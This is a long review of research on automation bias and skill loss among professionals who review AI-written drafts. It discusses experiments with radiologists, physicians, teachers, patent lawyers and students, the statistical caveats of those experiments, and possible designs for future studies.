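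One advantage of shared mistakes is that they are easier to correct than many agents' separate misconceptions. If a model suggests the wrong remedy for a software fault, hundreds of customers will come back with the same complaint, and the company can correct all the later replies by correcting the model. This depends on somebody noticing the pattern, which is likely when the mistake involves refunds and much less likely when replies to patients leave out a warning.

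## Are experienced reviewers less swayed by a wrong draft?

A senior doctor could catch more faulty drafts than a junior one because she knows more medicine, checks more carefully, or notices what is missing, such as a warning that the drafts keep leaving out. A doctor can have one of these abilities without the others, and most experiments measure only their combined result.

### Wrong advice on twelve mammograms

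The best-known comparison of junior and senior experts is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. Instead of a draft, the radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

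| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was right, but more than doubled it when the advice was wrong. The most senior group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI did.

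The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong far more often than real screening software. They also showed the radiologists a category and a heatmap instead of a written report. A wrong report takes more work to correct than a wrong category and includes reasons to believe it. But it also contains more statements that a radiologist can check against the image, so the effect of a wrong draft could be larger or smaller than these figures.

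The researchers did not have anyone read the mammograms without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so it is hard to tell whether the very experienced radiologists were less swayed or just knew more. Suppose that, without advice, inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the 12 mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 75%. Wrong advice would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and the very experienced group would have done better only because it started from a higher level.

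### Equally good without the AI

A smaller experiment included the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. The AI provided false markings on some of the scans. Without AI, the inexperienced group and the very experienced group each rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false markings, the inexperienced group's count fell to 7, while the very experienced group's stayed at 19. The moderately experienced group's count fell from 18 to 14.

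Since the groups did equally well without AI, the senior readers seem to have been harder to sway, though knowledge may still be the reason. One false alarm marked a harmless widening where a small artery begins. A novice might see nothing wrong there until the AI marks it, whereas an expert can recognise the widening as harmless and dismiss the mark. But each group had only a few people and 30 readings, too few to establish that very experienced readers are immune.

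Experienced readers may also keep checking when novices stop. When trainee radiologists and students corrected forms that an AI had filled in, the less experienced ones looked at the X-ray for about half as long as they did with a blank form, while the more experienced ones hardly changed how long they looked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Residents who changed a category cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI, while those who only became more confident mostly cited trust. The AI can therefore make a resident more confident in a reading without making her look at the image again.

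### Twenty hours of training

Knowing how AI fails is another kind of expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

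About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If all the harm came from the other three, the errors lowered the rate of correct diagnoses in those cases by almost 29 percentage points.

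The course clearly didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. But as Sánchez notes, everyone in the trial had taken it, so it may have helped a great deal or not at all. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice, and physicians given no advice might have scored lower than the 84.9%.

Junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate when AI gave them wrong recommendations than when they worked without AI. The review also says that people defer more when output is harder to check. A diagnosis in a draft letter is harder to check than a marked spot on a scan, so experts may lose some of their advantage when they review prose.

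### Five out of ten

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave reviewers a task that needed almost no expertise. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers, who had taught for about 20 years on average, one student exercise each. They told the teachers which of the student's five answers were right and suggested a grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too generous for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or to an AI grader.

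When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own grades averaged 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had made it, and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to the distance from the fair grade. When the suggestion was too generous, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, and the difference was not significant.

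Teachers didn't fully correct the harsh grade under either label, which matters more here than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, so the average teacher made only about half of the necessary correction even when overruling a colleague. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, since the page showed which answers were right. Haste might explain it, since the median teacher finished the survey in 7.2 minutes, according to Silicon Canals, and the only reward was a half-euro donation to charity. But haste alone should have affected both labels equally, so the AI label must have made teachers either check the harsh grade less or hesitate more to overrule it.

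No teacher graded this exercise without a suggested grade, so the distances from the fair grade don't measure only anchoring. A teacher who dislikes giving a 2 would have been too generous even without a suggestion. The result for generous grades is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade with the AI label to 0.41 points further away. That range includes the 0.30 found for harsh grades. The main reason to think the label works differently for harsh and generous grades is a combined analysis in which the difference was significant.

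Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take severity as a sign of competence, but their evidence is weak. Their explanation of the harsh result depends on the AI label making the grader seem more able, yet they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, and Silicon Canals points out that a teacher who has let a harsh mark stand has a reason to rate the grader well.

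The effect of the label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. For harsh grades, it was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the researchers warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. Nothing in the results suggests that education or confidence with technology made teachers less susceptible to the label.

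### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is a general willingness to take advice.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested whether telling people the source of a text changes how much they edit it. They hired 300 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to improve the abstracts of conference papers, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some participants received the published abstract and others a version by GPT-4o. In each group, the researchers told only some participants whether a person or an AI had written the text.

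When participants were not told the source, they changed an average of 310 characters in the human abstracts and 245 in the AI ones. When they were told, they changed 248 and 211. Telling people that a text came from AI therefore did not make them edit it more. The drop for human abstracts was statistically significant, but the drop for AI abstracts may be chance.

The human abstracts came from papers at leading conferences, so they probably didn't need more correction than the AI ones. Participants rated the AI abstracts as easier to read and edited less when a text read smoothly, which suggests that fluent wording discourages editing. But when participants with doctorates didn't know the source, they changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones, while less qualified participants did the opposite. Perhaps experience with academic writing helped the doctorate holders notice weaknesses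 despite the fluent wording. The researchers planted no errors, though, and heavy editing can be a matter of taste, so this is not evidence that doctorate holders catch more mistakes.

### Cancers without a mark

Expertise protects reviewers less when the AI overlooks something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

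These readers knew what a cancer looks like, since they found most of the same cancers without AI. With the prompts, they seem to have searched the unmarked areas less, so they had less chance to use that knowledge. The experiment had only ten readers and an unusually high share of AI errors, and it does not show whether senior readers resisted those errors better than junior ones.

A senior doctor might overlook the missing warning in the letter to Mr Ellis for the same reason. Researchers could test this by giving junior and senior doctors the same letter with either a false sentence added or a necessary one removed. If senior doctors caught the false sentence more often than junior doctors but missed the omission at least as often, hospitals would have little reason to rely on senior staff to catch omissions.

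### Thirty seconds per problem

Time pressure might cancel any advantage from experience, but the most direct test of this involved non-experts. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants from a university laboratory and an online panel seven problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting one to others.

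In the first of three experiments, people asked the chatbot about just over half of the problems. When it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the problems, while those with one solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident overall, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. The loss in accuracy is a better measure. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all problems. If the whole loss came from the 53% of problems on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points.

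In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced the accuracy of people working without AI from 47% to 33%. Yet people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). In the third, participants who earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants.

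These results suggest that rushed reviewers make more mistakes of their own without necessarily deferring more to the AI. It is unclear whether this applies to experts, because the experiments with radiologists and physicians varied the kind of advice, not the workload. The law students whose strong memos got worse in a hurried revision all had 20 minutes to revise, so that experiment didn't compare workloads either.

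### Experts who reject good advice

A reviewer who ignored every suggestion would score very well in an experiment where most suggestions were wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which makes agreement between the two seem stronger evidence than it is. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists gave a different rating from the AI in about one in six of the cases it rated correctly. Skilled people may just have less to gain from suggestions, as in customer support, where suggestions helped the weakest agents most.

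The benefit of experience is also easy to overlook when an AI is usually right. If the AI were wrong on 30% of mammograms, the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 71% and the inexperienced ones' about 62%. If it were wrong on only 1%, and each group responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, the figures would be 82% and 79%. The very experienced radiologists would still be more than twice as likely to give the right rating when the AI was wrong, but a hospital that compared only average accuracy would see a difference of only three percentage points.

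## Do professionals lose skill when they review instead of write?

The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment probably learned to read mammograms without AI. Mr Ellis's doctor knows what a swollen calf can mean partly because she spent years answering such messages herself. If people become good reviewers through that kind of practice, a profession that stops writing may eventually have too few of them.

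Reviewing drafts instead of writing could leave professionals less skilled in two ways. They could lose an ability they once had (*skill loss*), as when a doctor who has edited drafts for five years becomes slower to suspect a clot. They could also fail to acquire the ability at all (a failure of *skill formation*), which may happen to a doctor who has edited drafts since her first day at work. Neither problem will necessarily show in the messages a doctor sends, because the draft can make up for the missing skill.

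Researchers therefore have to measure *unaided performance*, which is how well she does the task without the AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for a person's unaided performance before a period of using AI and *K*₁ for the same thing afterwards. The change in skill is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

A change in someone's unaided test score doesn't by itself show how AI drafts affected their skill. Suppose a new lawyer scores 40, works from AI drafts for two years and then scores 55. If she would have reached 70 by writing her own documents, using the drafts left her 15 points lower, but a study that tested only lawyers who used drafts would report an improvement. An experienced lawyer who drops from 80 to 75 has lost skill, but she might have lost it without the drafts too. To measure the drafts' effect in either case, a study has to compare these lawyers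 with similar ones who kept writing their own documents.

### Operators who no longer operate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how people who supervise automated industrial plants lose the skill to run them. Engineers automate the ordinary work and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Without practice, operators' manual skill fades, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. But they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from the years when they ran the plants by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most training, since their operators get the least practice.

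A doctor who edits forty replies a day has more to do than an operator watching dials, because she reads every message and makes decisions about many of them. But she gets less practice at working out what is wrong with a patient before seeing a draft answer. Bainbridge's argument therefore gives a reason to expect her to get worse at writing and diagnosing from scratch. It is less clear that she would get worse at reviewing, which she practises all day.

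Research on learning suggests that the missing practice matters. People who have to recall an answer, check it and correct their own mistakes find practice harder and do worse during it, but they often remember more later. Psychologists call these demands *desirable difficulties*. A trainee who has to recall the warning signs of a clot is more likely to know them a month later than one who reads them in a draft and agrees. According to Fan, this effort is part of how people learn, so they may not learn if an assistant removes it.

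Not every difficulty is desirable, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who received direct feedback were about three times as likely to revise their work as those who received only prompts to reflect on it. The novices who got the prompts often didn't know what to do with them.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into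 cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are more plausible because no comparison group of doctors went without AI throughout. The obvious one is that doctors may have hurried or tired as their workload grew. The same centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, which was equally long, including 734 with AI. The patients may also have differed between autumn and winter. But after the AI arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so doctors could not simply have kept it for the patients most likely to have adenomas.

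Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes thousands of examinations to build. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI. Retesting the doctors after such a break would have helped to distinguish a habit from a lasting loss of skill.

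Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs further study, and cites only this study as evidence that clinicians lose unaided skill. Sánchez chose studies selectively, so others may have repeated the study. The same review describes a randomized trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Where the AI is always available, a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain of that size.

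The Polish study was about finding things in images, not reviewing drafts. A doctor doing a colonoscopy performs nearly the same task with the AI on or off, whereas editing a reply is a different task from writing one. Skill loss from drafts could be worse, because the editor gets less practice at starting from nothing, or milder, because a draft doesn't train her to wait for a signal. The study's figures don't show which is more likely.

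### Finished programs and weaker recall

There are randomized experiments on skill formation, though most are short. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn a new Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz without AI, and they hadn't finished the work significantly faster.

Fan reports a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer in the AI group did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. With only 52 people, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could have been slight or very large. The engineers were professionals but new to this library, so the experiment is about how people learn something new and gives no evidence that engineers forget what they already know.

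Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among 55 first-year computing students in Sydney, who completed three short C programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% for their code and the web search group 69%. On ten questions about the tasks, which students answered without seeing their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%.

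Both groups forgot very little in those two days, and the amount didn't differ significantly between them, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less initially rather than forgotten faster. But some of the questions covered details of the students' own solutions, and people remember less about code they didn't write. The ChatGPT group considered only 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% in the other group. The experiment also didn't test whether students could write another function, which they might still be able to do after forgetting how an earlier one handled an unusual input.

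In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) retested people on the same task without AI. They had 124 American adults use logical clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, some could accept a small penalty for a hint that revealed one object's position.

People who never had access to hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute between the first and last phases, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive hints and 1.32 for those with cheap hints. The evidence for this difference is weak, because Wu and colleagues compared only the no-hint and cheap-hint groups and used a one-sided test with a lenient threshold of 10%. Final accuracy was the same in all three groups. The difference in speed was clearer. In the last phase, the cheap-hint group took about 112 seconds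 per puzzle and the no-hint group took 92.

Performance with hints also poorly predicted performance without them. Predictions of people's final results based on their results in the middle phase were too high for those who had asked for hints and too low for those who hadn't. An employer who judges trainees by documents they produced with AI may make the same mistake.

### Students who learned more with AI

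A larger experiment than any of these three, which also tested people after a longer delay, found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and supervised everyone in person. All the students then took a short test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

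Students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were hardly better than the others', but the essays they wrote without help a week later were clearer and more relevant to the question.

The gain is probably larger for students who used AI, because only about 68% of those with access did. If access made no difference to the rest, the effect on users was about 0.27 / 0.68, or 0.40 standard deviations. The gain is still modest in practical terms, since the first test had five multiple-choice questions and 6.7 points is a third of one question. Some students with AI access broke the rules on that test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

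AI may have helped the students by changing how they spent their time. They worked about as long overall as the others, but spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more. Because the AI did some of the drafting, they had more time to study the topic they were tested on. In the programming experiments, by contrast, the AI could do much of the work that the quiz later tested. Perhaps drafts do little harm to a skill, or even improve it, when they replace other work.

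If this explanation is right, a doctor risks less skill by letting AI type the greeting and the standard advice on ice than by letting it work out why the calf is swollen. But the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks, tests and AI models, so the contrast between them only suggests this explanation. A proper test would use one task and randomly vary which part of it the AI does.

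Other results are just as divided. Fan describes a group of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Fan also describes a study in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. In law, the students in the Minnesota trial understood their sources equally well with and without AI. Stanford's Julian Nyarko contrasts that trial with a Cornell study in which students who began with AI did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). Support agents kept some of their speed when their assistant failed.

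### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

Many of these researchers suggest that the findings differ because people learn when they use AI to support their own thinking but not when they use it as a replacement. The results fit this explanation well. Among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, those who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug the code scored much lower. Of the students who used AI in Contractor and Reyes's study, 49% mostly worked with it, for example by asking it to explain a concept, and 32% mostly had it do the work. The first group's test gains lasted the week, but the second group's essays were better only while they had the AI. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, the time people spent working alone before asking for a hint predicted how much they improved. The number of hints they requested didn't, once the researchers allowed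 for that time and for initial ability.

None of these comparisons can prove the explanation, because the participants chose how to use the AI. Suppose 100 people use an AI tool. Half are strong and will score 70 on the final test however they use it, and half are weak and will score 50. Of the strong people, 40 ask for explanations and 10 have the AI do the work. Of the weak people, 10 ask for explanations and 40 have the AI do the work. The average scores are then

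explanations: (40 × 70 + 10 × 50) / 50 = 66

AI does the work: (10 × 70 + 40 × 50) / 50 = 54

The gap is 12 points, although how people used the AI had no effect on anyone. Testing people beforehand, as Wu and colleagues did, removes part of this problem. People may still differ in motivation, and those who are already failing to learn something may ask for the answer sooner.

Trials that randomly assign people to different kinds of help give better evidence. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed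 their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. There the person wrote and the AI commented, which is nearly the reverse of reviewing an AI draft.

These trials show that the design of the help matters, but they don't necessarily show that thinking is the reason. Teachers designed the hints in the hint version, so it may have taught better for other reasons too. Fan notes that researchers can assign a type of assistant but not how someone thinks while using it, because one student can ignore a hint's purpose and another can study a ready-made answer carefully. Thinking is probably at least part of the reason, since many different results fit that explanation. Nobody has yet shown how much of the thinking, or which part of it, professionals have to keep doing to maintain their skill.

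### What usage records leave out

AI companies have records of far more people than any experiment could recruit. One of the largest sets, the Anthropic Economic Index, covers more than four million conversations with Claude and labels about 57% of use as collaboration and 43% as handing over a task. But these records don't measure what users can do alone. A trainee and an expert may both ask for a contract clause and get the same one, even though only the expert could have written it without help. Fan also points out that the records come mostly from people who already have the relevant skills, while the experiments mostly involve people who are still learning.

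Results on supervised and unsupervised tests can move in opposite directions. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The unsupervised results alone would have suggested that the students were learning more.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 to look for a link between how they practised and how they performed in contests that prohibit AI. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so he or she looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among programmers with no record of reaching two elite contests, those with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating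 points, or 6% of the average gain. Those who had reached the contests showed no significant loss. In one of the contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted more towards this pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, exclude people who let it do their practice for them. That is plausible, but a programmer may also solve problems at the first attempt because she is skilled. The difference between the two groups nearly disappears under Yao's most pessimistic assumption about the people missing from the data. Even if Yao's interpretation is right, it describes how contests select people and leaves open how AI affects an individual programmer's skill.

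### Three months of patent drafting

The experiment closest to the work of professional reviewers involved patent lawyers. A patent's *claims* define what the inventor can stop others from doing, and one careless word, such as "essential", can narrow them. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. For three months, 90 of them had an AI writing tool and 43 did not. Park's detailed Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the tool and the tests. The tool could rewrite a sentence, add text, comment on a document or search it for inconsistencies.

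Lawyers who used the AI tool wrote better patent drafts than the control group, by 0.34 standard deviations after about ten days and 0.38 after about 90. Those with less than seven years' experience gained most. Both groups then corrected an error-filled patent draft without AI. The lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher overall, according to the newsletter The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Among senior lawyers, the difference was 0.45. Junior lawyers who had used the tool did no better on average than those who hadn't. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores were more spread out, with more strong and more low ones.

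Three months of working with AI did not make these lawyers worse at reviewing on average, and may have made the senior ones better. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about skill loss. Autor draws a gloomier conclusion for juniors, calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (2026).

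That conclusion rests on very few people. Only 24 junior lawyers took the unaided test, and 7 of them were in the control group. With groups of 17 and 7, a rough 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7)

or about 0.9 standard deviations either way. An average difference near zero is therefore compatible with a large gain or a large loss. By the same method, the margin for the seniors is about 0.5, so their gain isn't secure either, although the researchers' own analysis may be more precise. Two other results point the same way as Autor's conclusion. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with better grades tended to gain more from AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the gap in output between people with more and less education, but that a gap remained in a follow-up task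 without AI.

The test may also have favoured the lawyers who had used the tool, because the researchers had generated the faulty draft with AI. After three months of reading AI text, these lawyers may have known its typical faults, which helps in reviewing but isn't the same as understanding patents better. The AI group also never had to write a patent unaided after the three months, so the trial can't show whether they had become worse at writing.

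About a third of the lawyers in each group dropped out before the last test. Autor's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), had included correcting drafts in both rounds of tests, but the lawyers did this only at the end, so there is no early score to compare with the later one. Google also had a stake in the result. It built the tool, paid for the study and employed all of Autor's co-authors, and the firms draft patents for Google (Lichtenberg and Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The graders worked for another law firm and didn't know who had used AI, which limits how much Google's stake could have affected the scores.

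### A study that lasts for years

None of these studies followed professionals through years of editing AI drafts and then tested them without AI. Yao's study covers years, but it concerns competitive programmers and relies on guesses about who used AI. The patent trial tested professionals without AI, but it lasted three months. Fan found no study that linked, on any meaningful scale, records of people's use of general-purpose AI assistants to the same people's later performance without AI.

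A study that could answer the question would randomly assign professionals to start from AI drafts or to write for themselves, and would last at least two years. Newcomers and experienced people would need separate comparisons, because newcomers may fail to acquire a skill that the others may lose. At the beginning and again each year, everyone would take two kinds of unaided test, one in which they write from scratch, for example by answering a message like Mr Ellis's, and one in which they correct a faulty draft. The cases would be new each time, and the graders would not know who had worked with AI. Anyone whose scores fell would take the tests again after a month without AI drafts, to see whether the skill came back.

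Such a study would have to be much larger than the patent trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16 / *d*² people in each group. For a difference of 0.3, that is 178. With separate comparisons for newcomers and experienced people there are four groups, or about 710 people. The first test makes the study more efficient, because it accounts for differences that existed from the start. If its scores have a correlation of *r* with the later ones, the number falls to

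(1 − *r*²) × 16 / *d*²

With a correlation of 0.7, each group needs about 91 people, or 363 in all. If a third drop out, as in the patent trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 540.

The group without AI may be a bigger obstacle than recruitment, since few employers or professionals would now agree to go years without it. Employers could instead vary how often drafts appear. The software might offer one doctor a draft for 90% of her messages and another for 50%, chosen at random, so that the second doctor writes five times as many replies herself. Everyone would still get help with much of their work, and the researchers could see whether the doctors who wrote more kept more of their skill. They would also have to check whether the doctors wrote the other replies themselves, because a doctor who gets no draft from the clinic's software can easily ask a chatbot on her phone for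 one.

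## Which ways of working make reviewers catch more errors?

Telling doctors to be careful may not be enough to make them catch bad AI drafts. A clinic can also ask for a doctor's opinion before showing the draft, change what the draft contains, add checks while the doctor reads, or test the doctor's work afterwards. Most experiments have tested asking for an opinion first, usually with diagnoses or short answers instead of drafted text.

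### An answer before the advice

A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before reading an AI draft doesn't have to start from the draft's answer. She can also compare the two, and a difference can prompt her to check.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two milder ways of making people think first. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI suggested answers with reasons and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Before seeing it, others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

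| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Made to think first | 57% | 27% |

The three ways of making people think first did not differ significantly. They helped when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who had to think first chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Thinking first seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad.

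In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. When the AI reported a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who answered first agreed 65% of the time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Those who answered first changed only about 5% of the answers that the AI disagreed with.

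On findings where experts usually agree, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If *e* is the share of findings on which the AI is wrong, judging first improves overall accuracy only if

4*e* > 2(1 − *e*)

or if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6% of the time. The differences are small and imprecise, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it shows why a remedy that makes reviewers more independent can also make them less accurate.

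Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran the closest trial in human medicine, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (online 2025, journal 2026). They gave 70 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group worked alone first, then gave the AI their answers and read its response.

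Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% before using the AI and 82% after, and the difference between the two groups' final scores may be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. They also took less time, averaging 631 seconds per case, compared with 723 for the physicians who judged first and followed the instructions.

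The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians usually gained by moving towards its answers. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence on whether judging first protects a doctor from a bad draft. It also showed that a doctor's answer can sway the AI, even when the AI is told to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read them and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor is therefore more likely to get an independent second opinion if she withholds her answer until the AI has replied.

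### Links to the evidence

Linking each statement to its source makes checking quicker, which should also make it more thorough. In Lijo's example, if links cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, the reviewer should keep checking until only 0.17% of drafts still contain an error, instead of 0.85%.

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians gave a usability score of 86 out of 100 to a tool that links each sentence of a summary to the patient's record, and said it made checking easier. These ratings don't show that the clinicians caught more errors.

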